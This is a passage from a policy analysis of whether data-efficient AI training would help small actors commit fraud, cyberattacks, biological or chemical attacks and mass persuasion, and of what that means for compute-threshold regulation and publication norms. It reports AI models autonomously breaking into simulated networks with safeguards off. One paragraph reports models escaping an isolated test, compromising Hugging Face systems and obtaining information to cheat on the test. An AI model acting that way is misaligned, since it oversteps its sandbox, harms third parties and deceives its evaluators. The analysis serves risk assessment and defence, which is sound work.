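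| Materials and access | Binds for fraud (accounts, ways to move money) | Binds (a way in, and time before detection) | Binds strongly (materials, a laboratory) | Binds strongly (an audience) | Hardly at all |
| Money | Rarely binds | Rarely binds | Binds | Binds if the actor has to buy an audience | Only the cost of data and training |
| Willingness | Rarely binds | Rarely binds | Binds for most people | Rarely binds | No |

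### Fraud and harassment

A fraud ring can already generate thousands of messages for a few dollars and imitate a voice from a few seconds of speech. It still has to reach victims, control convincing accounts and move the money before a bank stops the payment. If the ring can launder the proceeds of only ten frauds a week, a model that finds a hundred people willing to pay adds little to its income. Existing models can still save the ring labour, because they can write the weeks of messages that a romance scam may take and that a person used to write.

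AI that learns from less data could help a fraud ring imitate a particular employee's writing from a handful of emails. This would matter most at the start of a fraud, because criminals who have broken into the employee's mailbox already have plenty of examples.

Harassment faces far fewer other barriers. Someone who makes a fake nude image of a classmate knows the victim and doesn't need to move any money. But free tools already produce such images from very few photographs, so greater data efficiency would change little here either.

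### Breaking into computer networks

The argument that other barriers limit serious harm is weakest for cyberattacks, because the work is digital, developers train models heavily on code, and a program can usually check immediately whether a step has worked.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In one simulation, The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

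AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

These networks had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a security team, an attacker would get through all of them unnoticed only 19% of the time. At 1% per step, the figure would be 72%.

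AISI has since built Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

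Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools. The models had to work out an unfamiliar network as they attacked it, which is a kind of learning from very little data. Current models can therefore already do some of what makes data-efficient learning worrying in cybersecurity.

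The test was still easier than a real attack on a well-run organisation. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching for intruders. A configuration mistake also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

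In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and compromised systems at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The attack shows that these abilities work outside simulations, though it wasn't misuse, because nobody had asked for it.

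### What it costs to run an attack

A model can often do better with more tokens, because it can try more approaches and recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling added five points, for example, a model that succeeded 30% of the time with one million tokens would succeed 50% of the time with 16 million and 60% with 64 million. Each equal gain therefore takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

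*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and that this required no special technical skill from the person running the model. Newer models also did more with the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of the scenario The Last Ones, while Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

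The gains from using more tokens don't continue forever. AISI expected the first version of Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, but McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the later version levelled off before that point, when its average was still below the full number of steps. Three of the five models they compared on The Last Ones were still improving at the token limit.

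AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost of a 100-million-token run for several models. The table adds the median cost of success on Zero Energy, as Help Net Security reported it.

| Model | Type | Cost of one run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | $1.19 | The Last Ones: did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $46 | The Last Ones: got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
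| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | $85 | The Last Ones: 16 of 32 steps on average |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed, safeguards off | $168 | Zero Energy: succeeded in all 12 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed, safeguards off | $429 | Zero Energy: succeeded in all 11 completed runs |

The open-weight figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran those models through other providers, so its costs may have differed. A small actor could still easily afford any run in the table.

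A much higher figure of $12,500 has circulated for one Mythos Preview attempt. Crosley explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this figure comes from pricing all 100 million tokens at the output rate of $125 per million, although input tokens cost only $25 per million. It is therefore an upper limit. If three in ten attempts succeed, each success would cost at most about $42,000, less than a thousandth of what criminals took from Ubiquiti.

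Attackers can also repeat a run if it is cheap. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. In a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. Repetition also doesn't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

### What still limits small attackers

The main obstacle for a small actor is finding a model that is capable enough and will not refuse harmful requests. AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards that apply in public deployment. Safeguards barely hindered its tests of the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, but those models were less capable, performing like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match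 the latest jumps in ability. If the lag stays similar, small actors will get a model as capable as Astra within months, even without an advance in data efficiency.

Some human skill is still useful. When AISI used AI systems to look for weaknesses in one of its own computing platforms, a model used less than £150 in tokens to find a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. AISI needed its most experienced engineers to separate the important reports from the noise. But an attacker can act on the first weakness that works, without having to assess every warning as a defender does.

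Many organisations are also much easier to attack than Zero Energy. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers combine security-testing software with cheap open-weight models, or with other models accessed through illegal resellers. None of the vulnerabilities they exploit is new, but AI lets them attack faster and more persistently at little cost. Some of the attacks have breached systems or taken services offline.

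Old weaknesses seem to be enough for attackers. In the NCSC's annual figures, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or exploitation of a remote service, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Models have already learned from plenty of public material about common software, so better data efficiency would add little to attacks of this kind.

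Learning from less data could matter more for unusual systems, such as old equipment in a power station with few public manuals. A model that could master that equipment from one manual and a little practice would remove some of the protection of obscurity. The attacker would still need a way into the station's network and time to work before anyone noticed.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Extra computing power can't replace a laboratory, and it may not improve a model's advice much. On a test of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million increased the average score by only about 0.3 points. This is only weak evidence, because letting the models revise their answers did help and medical advice differs from laboratory work.

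Tests of written work suggest that AI has a large effect. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the group with the model would have. Someone with a feasible plan would still have much work to do to produce a virus.

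#### A laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models helped beginners do practical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

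The trial ran for eight weeks between June and August 2025. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a relatively safe substitute. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list.

Three of the tasks made up the core of the process: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people with only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

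The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the four tasks that followed basic pipetting into 22 smaller steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models would make someone about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access might have no effect or even lower the chance of success, but a very large benefit is unlikely. If the factor of 1.4 applied to the whole core process, it would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to only about 9%.

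The trial can't rule out a useful effect, because far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In the DNA task, the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because many laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe.

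#### What newer models and better learning could change

The participants used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, especially once developers connect models to specialised biology tools or laboratory automation.

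Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a malicious beginner. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to use the product of one task in the next. The trial therefore mainly tests skill, and a beginner would still need a laboratory even with perfect tutoring.

A system that could learn a technique from a few video demonstrations, then watch a beginner and correct their mistakes, might still teach some of the skills the participants lacked. But someone would have to record the demonstrations and connect the system to a camera in the laboratory.

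People who already have a laboratory stand to gain more. CSIS describes research published in August 2026 in which scientists used language models trained on genomes to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They generated thousands of designs, made and tested nearly 300, and found 16 that worked. A more data-efficient model might have learned more from each failure and needed fewer tests. CSIS argues that the work required too much expertise and equipment to suggest that a beginner could soon make a biological weapon. It also argues that AI may make a well-resourced laboratory or a skilled insider more capable.

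Chemical weapons are subject to similar physical limits. A model can help with chemistry, but it can't provide controlled materials or suitable equipment. Chemicals also don't reproduce, so a larger attack needs more of them, and training a model on less data doesn't reduce the amount needed.

### Mass persuasion

At DeepSeek's off-peak price, writing a different 500-token message to each of a million people would cost about $300. Getting a million people to read and believe those messages is much harder. As CSIS points out, AI can produce propaganda in bulk, but political influence also requires an audience and a presence on the platforms people use. A small actor with no followers lacks both, while a political movement or a state broadcaster may already have them.

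It is also hard to learn what works. A fraudster knows that a message succeeded when the victim pays, but a propagandist who sees a million views can't easily tell whether anyone voted differently. Even a system that can learn from a few examples will learn little if nobody can tell which ones succeeded.

Data efficiency could matter more in languages with little written text, where a model's writing may be too awkward to pass for a native speaker's. If a model could become fluent from a few hundred documents, someone could use it to target communities that poor machine writing had partly protected. Small communities may also be easier to reach, since a few active accounts in their main discussion groups could be enough. The same progress would also bring useful AI services to speakers of those languages.

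### Who would try?

AI that learns from less data doesn't give anyone a reason to cause harm. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations. Fraud and computer crime pay well, so many people already attempt them. Far fewer people want to kill large numbers of strangers, and fewer still would spend months learning how. Participants in the laboratory trial were paid by the hour and promised a bonus, and they attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, but most still failed.

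By making a task easier, AI could persuade more people to attempt it, which might matter more than how much it helps each of them. Suppose ten people attempt something that each has a 1% chance of achieving. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%. If AI makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, this rises to 13%. If AI instead leads a hundred people to try, each still with a 1% chance, it rises to 63%. Hong and colleagues measured only how much AI helps people who have already started, so their trial doesn't show how many more would start.

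## What would it change for regulation and defence?

Most current rules for the most capable AI models apply only above a certain amount of training compute. This limit makes sense while a dangerous model takes thousands of chips to train, because few companies can afford that many chips and it is hard to hide them. If a small group could train an equally capable model on a small amount of rented hardware, those rules would no longer cover it.

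### Which rules depend on compute

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models about as capable as the most advanced ones, to test their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft. Regulators presume that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (as amended up to 27 July 2026). At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, that much compute costs about $19 million. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise estimated tens of millions of euros. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

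California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers above the threshold to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

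The December 2025 version of New York's AI safety law also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Davis Polk's account of the final law doesn't mention this rule. If better data efficiency makes distillation cheaper, more of the capable models in circulation will be distilled copies that no threshold covers.

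The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also uses 10^26. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would originally have barred states from adding certain duties, but one of its sponsors now proposes to let stronger state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws so far have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

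American export controls limit who can buy the most advanced AI chips, particularly in China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. Such controls can hold back a state or a large foreign company that needs tens of thousands of chips, but they do much less against a criminal group that needs a hundred and can rent them.

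Compute has advantages as a basis for regulation. Kembery's Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), notes that few companies can afford very large training runs, that regulators can estimate a model's capabilities from its compute before release, and that chips are physical objects that people can count and trace. California must review its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this. Compute does well on both points, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists.

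### A method that saves data but uses more compute

Suppose a developer can train a dangerous model with 10^25 FLOP by standard methods. By the earlier estimate from the Chinchilla formula, training a larger model on a fifth of the data would take 12 times as much compute. The run would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $230 million. It would be well above the EU's threshold and also above California's and New York's. Export controls would also constrain the developer more, since it would need more chips. Most of the language-model methods tested so far use more compute to make up for less data in this way, so they don't make the rules less effective.

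The main exception is a specialised model for a field with little data. The earlier example, an ensemble trained on 20 billion tokens, would take about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the EU's threshold, even though it uses compute wastefully. AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP, according to Pilz and colleagues, or a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Under the guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or images or video from text, so most biological models would probably fall outside these rules whatever their size.

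### A method that saves both

The table shows what would happen to a training run that now takes slightly more than 10^26 FLOP if a new method reduced the compute it needed. The costs are for rented H100s.

| Reduction in compute | FLOP needed | Cost | California and New York thresholds | EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | $190 million | Above | Above |
| 10 times | 10^25 | $19 million | Below | Just above |
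| 100 times | 10^24 | $1.9 million | Below | Below |
| 1,000 times | 10^23 | $190,000 | Below | Below |

In the last row, a hundred H100s could finish the run in 29 days. To a rental company, the order would look like any small startup's. The Commission also uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough guide to whether a language model counts as general-purpose, so if the run needed slightly less compute, the developer might avoid even the basic duties to document the model.

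Ordinary progress erodes the thresholds too, though more slowly. Because they count operations, only better algorithms erode them, not cheaper chips. If algorithms cut the necessary compute 2.8-fold each year, as in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take less than 10^25 after about 2.2 years and less than 10^23 after 6.7. A breakthrough could make the same thousandfold cut at once, before legislators could respond.

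Regulators could lower the thresholds, and Article 51 obliges the Commission to do so when better algorithms make it necessary. But a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover a repeat of Chinchilla, which took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train and which free models now far surpass. According to the Commission, 10^23 FLOP is typical for models with only a billion parameters trained on large datasets. Many harmless models built by older methods would therefore face the same duties as a dangerous one built by the new method.

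The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its compute, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. This power would matter much more after a breakthrough. However, Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset and the amount of compute among the criteria. A data-efficient model could look unremarkable on all of these, so the Commission would have to rely on tests of what it can do. The Commission might also learn of the model late, since its FAQ says the duty to notify depends on the compute threshold.

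California's law has a similar gap. A large company whose new model needed only 10^23 FLOP would not have to publish a report on it, even if the law covered the company's other models. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report critical incidents involving models below the threshold. The legislators wrote that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation.

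Most of these rules already don't cover fine-tuning. In the EU, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that much compute would cost over $6 million, while a useful fine-tuning run can cost a few tens of dollars. California's duties apply only to people who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so downloading a frontier model and adapting it doesn't trigger them.

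Rules such as a duty to publish safety reports are useful because they let governments learn about dangerous capabilities from law-abiding companies and influence how those companies release their models. Criminal groups would ignore such rules anyway. A method that saved both data and compute would increase the number of lawful developers governments need to watch, from a handful to perhaps thousands.

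### Regulating algorithms, data and smaller computers

Kembery thinks governments should prepare for this by paying more attention to things other than large data centres. He cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. Compounding the earlier rate of 3.9-fold a year gives a similar fall of about 900-fold. He expects small models, unreported models and training on scattered computers to become harder for regulators to see.

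For algorithms and finished models, he favours structured access, which lets people use a model without getting enough information to copy it or remove its safeguards. The level of access would depend on research into how much it helps legitimate and malicious users. He also wants research communities to identify "capability keys", information that can be used to draw new abilities out of a model with little extra compute. His examples include powerful fine-tuning datasets and efficient ways to train across many computers. A recipe for learning from far less data would clearly belong on the list.

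For marketplaces that rent out scattered computers, Kembery suggests requiring identification only from customers who use more than a certain amount. The limit would be hard to set. The thousandfold-cheaper run in the table takes about 69,000 chip-hours. If anonymous customers could use 5,000 hours each, an actor with 14 accounts could complete it, although dividing the work would probably slow it down. A much lower limit would affect many students and small companies. Kembery takes the loss of privacy seriously and says governments should leave these marketplaces alone if research finds that they don't really increase risk, which may be true at present.

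The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, similarly warns that restricting chips may not be enough once capable models are cheap, and that governments may need to regulate data, algorithms and new research. But these are harder to control than chips. Anyone can copy an algorithm, and to restrict one, a regulator would first have to recognise its importance, often from small-scale experiments. In Kembery's most extreme case, dangerous capabilities need only about as much computing power as a smartphone has, and governments would have to police nearly every device.

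### Using the delay to prepare

Pilz and colleagues still think governments should concentrate on the largest developers and prepare during the "critical period" before a new capability reaches malicious actors. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz recommend that governments require these developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share the results. Governments could then strengthen defences, and in some cases gain time by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in 2025 for adapting to the spread of AI capabilities instead of trying to prevent it.

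Defenders need more than a warning to prepare. Pilz and colleagues point out that companies may have no commercial reason to build defensive tools, so governments may have to pay for them. An automated defence for a power company might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which creates new risks. Protecting people from AI-written manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages. If defence proves impossible or too intrusive, Pilz and colleagues would consider stronger measures, including moratoria on particular areas of research.

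This strategy depends on the delay being long enough to prepare defences. A published thousandfold improvement or an open-weight release could cut the earlier example's five-year wait to months or less. Governments that start preparing only when a frontier model shows a new ability could then be too late. They would do better to begin with defences that take years to build and are useful against many threats, such as replacing outdated software in hospitals.

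### Should researchers publish efficient methods?

Some people would lengthen the delay by holding back the most powerful methods. A developer can't take back a training method after publishing it, or patch it like a faulty program. If a method cut the cost of a dangerous model from $190 million to $190,000, keeping the method private for even a year could give software makers time to use the new models to repair their software. Kembery argues that scientists already accept some such limits, since companies protect trade secrets and nobody wants information about nuclear weapons to circulate freely.

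One reason to publish a method for efficient training is that most of its readers would be students, companies and researchers with no wish to hurt anyone. Many defenders also have small budgets. A hospital network or a volunteer who maintains free software could use the method to adapt a model to their own systems from a few examples, which neither could afford to do with current methods. Secrecy would deny them this help, while a well-funded attacker might still steal the method or hire someone who knows it. Secrecy would also leave one company with an enormous advantage that outsiders couldn't examine.

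Regulators need to know about efficient methods too. The Commission can't adjust its threshold for an algorithmic improvement it doesn't know about, and independent researchers can't test whether old safeguards still work against a training method they can't use. Kembery accepts that information about fixing faults and saving energy should spread. He also admits that the outputs of language models are hard to predict, so reviewers would often fail to spot dangerous information.

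The case for publishing is strongest for methods that save data by using more compute, because small actors would gain little from them. It is also fairly strong for modest improvements, which several teams are likely to find anyway. Restriction makes more sense for a sudden, very large saving in data and compute, particularly if only one team has found it. That team could tell governments first, let trusted laboratories check the result and test existing safeguards, and publish after an agreed period. But no rule described above requires a developer to report a new training method, and a company that kept one secret for profit might not give defenders early access.

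### When does cheap capability favour attackers?

Preparation only works if defenders can use the time better than attackers can. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined the similar question of who benefits when attackers and defenders both invest more. According to Pilz and colleagues, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the answer varied greatly between military scenarios and that some technologies, such as missiles, probably favour attack.

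The answer can change within one field. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and the program's maker each have the same chance of finding any given flaw, independently. The maker repairs every flaw it finds.

| Each side's chance of finding a flaw | Flaws the attacker can use if customers install repairs | Flaws the attacker can use if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
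| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

Better tools for finding software flaws help the attacker at first, because both sides still miss many flaws and the attacker often finds ones the maker has missed. Once the tools can find nearly every flaw, the maker fixes almost all the ones the attacker could have used. But the fixes protect only customers who install them, and every improvement in the tools puts the others at greater risk.

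The maker does much better if it gets good tools first. If it finds 90% of the flaws while attackers can still find only 50%, the attackers have 5 usable flaws instead of 25. These figures assume that the two searches are independent, but in reality both sides would find many of the same flaws, especially if they used similar models. That would favour the maker if it searched first, because it would repair those flaws before attackers found them.

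Old industrial equipment is harder to protect, because its manufacturer may no longer exist and its owner may be unable to switch it off for repairs. The owner might then have no way to fix the flaws that a model found.

#### Giving defenders strong models first

Anthropic applied this reasoning to Mythos Preview. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that the company restricted the model to vetted partners through its Project Glasswing programme, to reduce misuse and give cybersecurity systems time to adapt. People without formal security training could reportedly use the model to find flaws and build working attacks. This is a reason to restrict the model, but it also suggests that organisations without security experts could benefit from it.

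This may give defenders only a short lead if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind. Large software companies can fix a lot of code in that time, but their customers may take much longer to install the updates. The recent AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described used known vulnerabilities, so finding new ones faster wouldn't have prevented them.

Anthropic's programme is a sensible use of the critical period, but restricting access doesn't by itself show that defenders used their lead well. Better evidence would be how many serious flaws the partners fixed, and what share of users installed the fixes, before open-weight models could find the same flaws. A fall in successful attacks on participating organisations, compared with similar organisations outside the programme, would be stronger evidence still.

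#### Why biology is different

Protecting people from a new disease takes longer than sending out a software update. Suppose that designing a vaccine takes 100 days, and testing and manufacturing it take another 300. A model that made the design work ten times faster would reduce the total only from 400 days to 310. Someone who wanted to cause an outbreak wouldn't have to run safety trials or protect a whole population.

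The physical work that slows vaccine makers also slows attackers. Pilz and colleagues recommend controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which can stop someone who already has the necessary knowledge. These measures would remain useful after a breakthrough in data efficiency, because they don't depend on how an attacker trained a model or whether they used one. They are also a better use of a short delay than trying to invent a cure for every possible threat.

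Defenders can do very little about some kinds of harm. A school can punish a pupil who makes a fake nude image of a classmate, and a website can remove it, but neither can make everyone forget it. Giving defenders earlier access to a better model doesn't help the victim much. Cheap, capable AI most favours attackers when one success is enough, the damage is hard to reverse, and protection depends on many people acting quickly.

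### What would give warning

The clearest warning would be a published method that reduced both data and compute in a substantial training run. By the usual rules, training a model with about nine billion parameters on 180 billion tokens takes 10^22 FLOP and costs around $19,000. If a new method matched that model with 18 billion tokens and 10^21 FLOP, it would be hard to dismiss the result as limited to tiny models, because the run would use more than ten times as much text as the largest test in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Other teams could repeat both runs for about $21,000. The result would be more worrying if the saving stayed the same or grew in larger models.

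A record in BabyLM or on Atari games would be much weaker evidence, because progress on such small tasks may not carry over. A model that matched the frontier and was cheap to train would also need careful examination, because its developer might have trained it on a stronger model's answers. In that case, it would show that copying had become easier, not that anyone could reach the frontier from little data. A model that matched the frontier with less than 10^25 FLOP and no such help would be a reason for the Commission to use its power to designate models and for California to revise its definitions.

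The signs of a secret breakthrough would be less direct. A leading developer might stop buying expert data while its models kept improving at specialised work, or a small company might release a frontier-level model that seemed beyond its known budget. Researchers could also repeat the *Deep Ignorance* experiment every year with the newest training methods. If restoring the filtered knowledge took 3 million tokens instead of more than 300 million, developers should stop relying on filtering for new open-weight releases.

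Reports from police and security agencies would show whether small actors were using the new methods. The malicious users in these reports now mostly rent, steal or download models that someone else trained. If investigators began to find criminal groups that had trained capable models from scratch on a few hundred rented chips, the delay would already be over.
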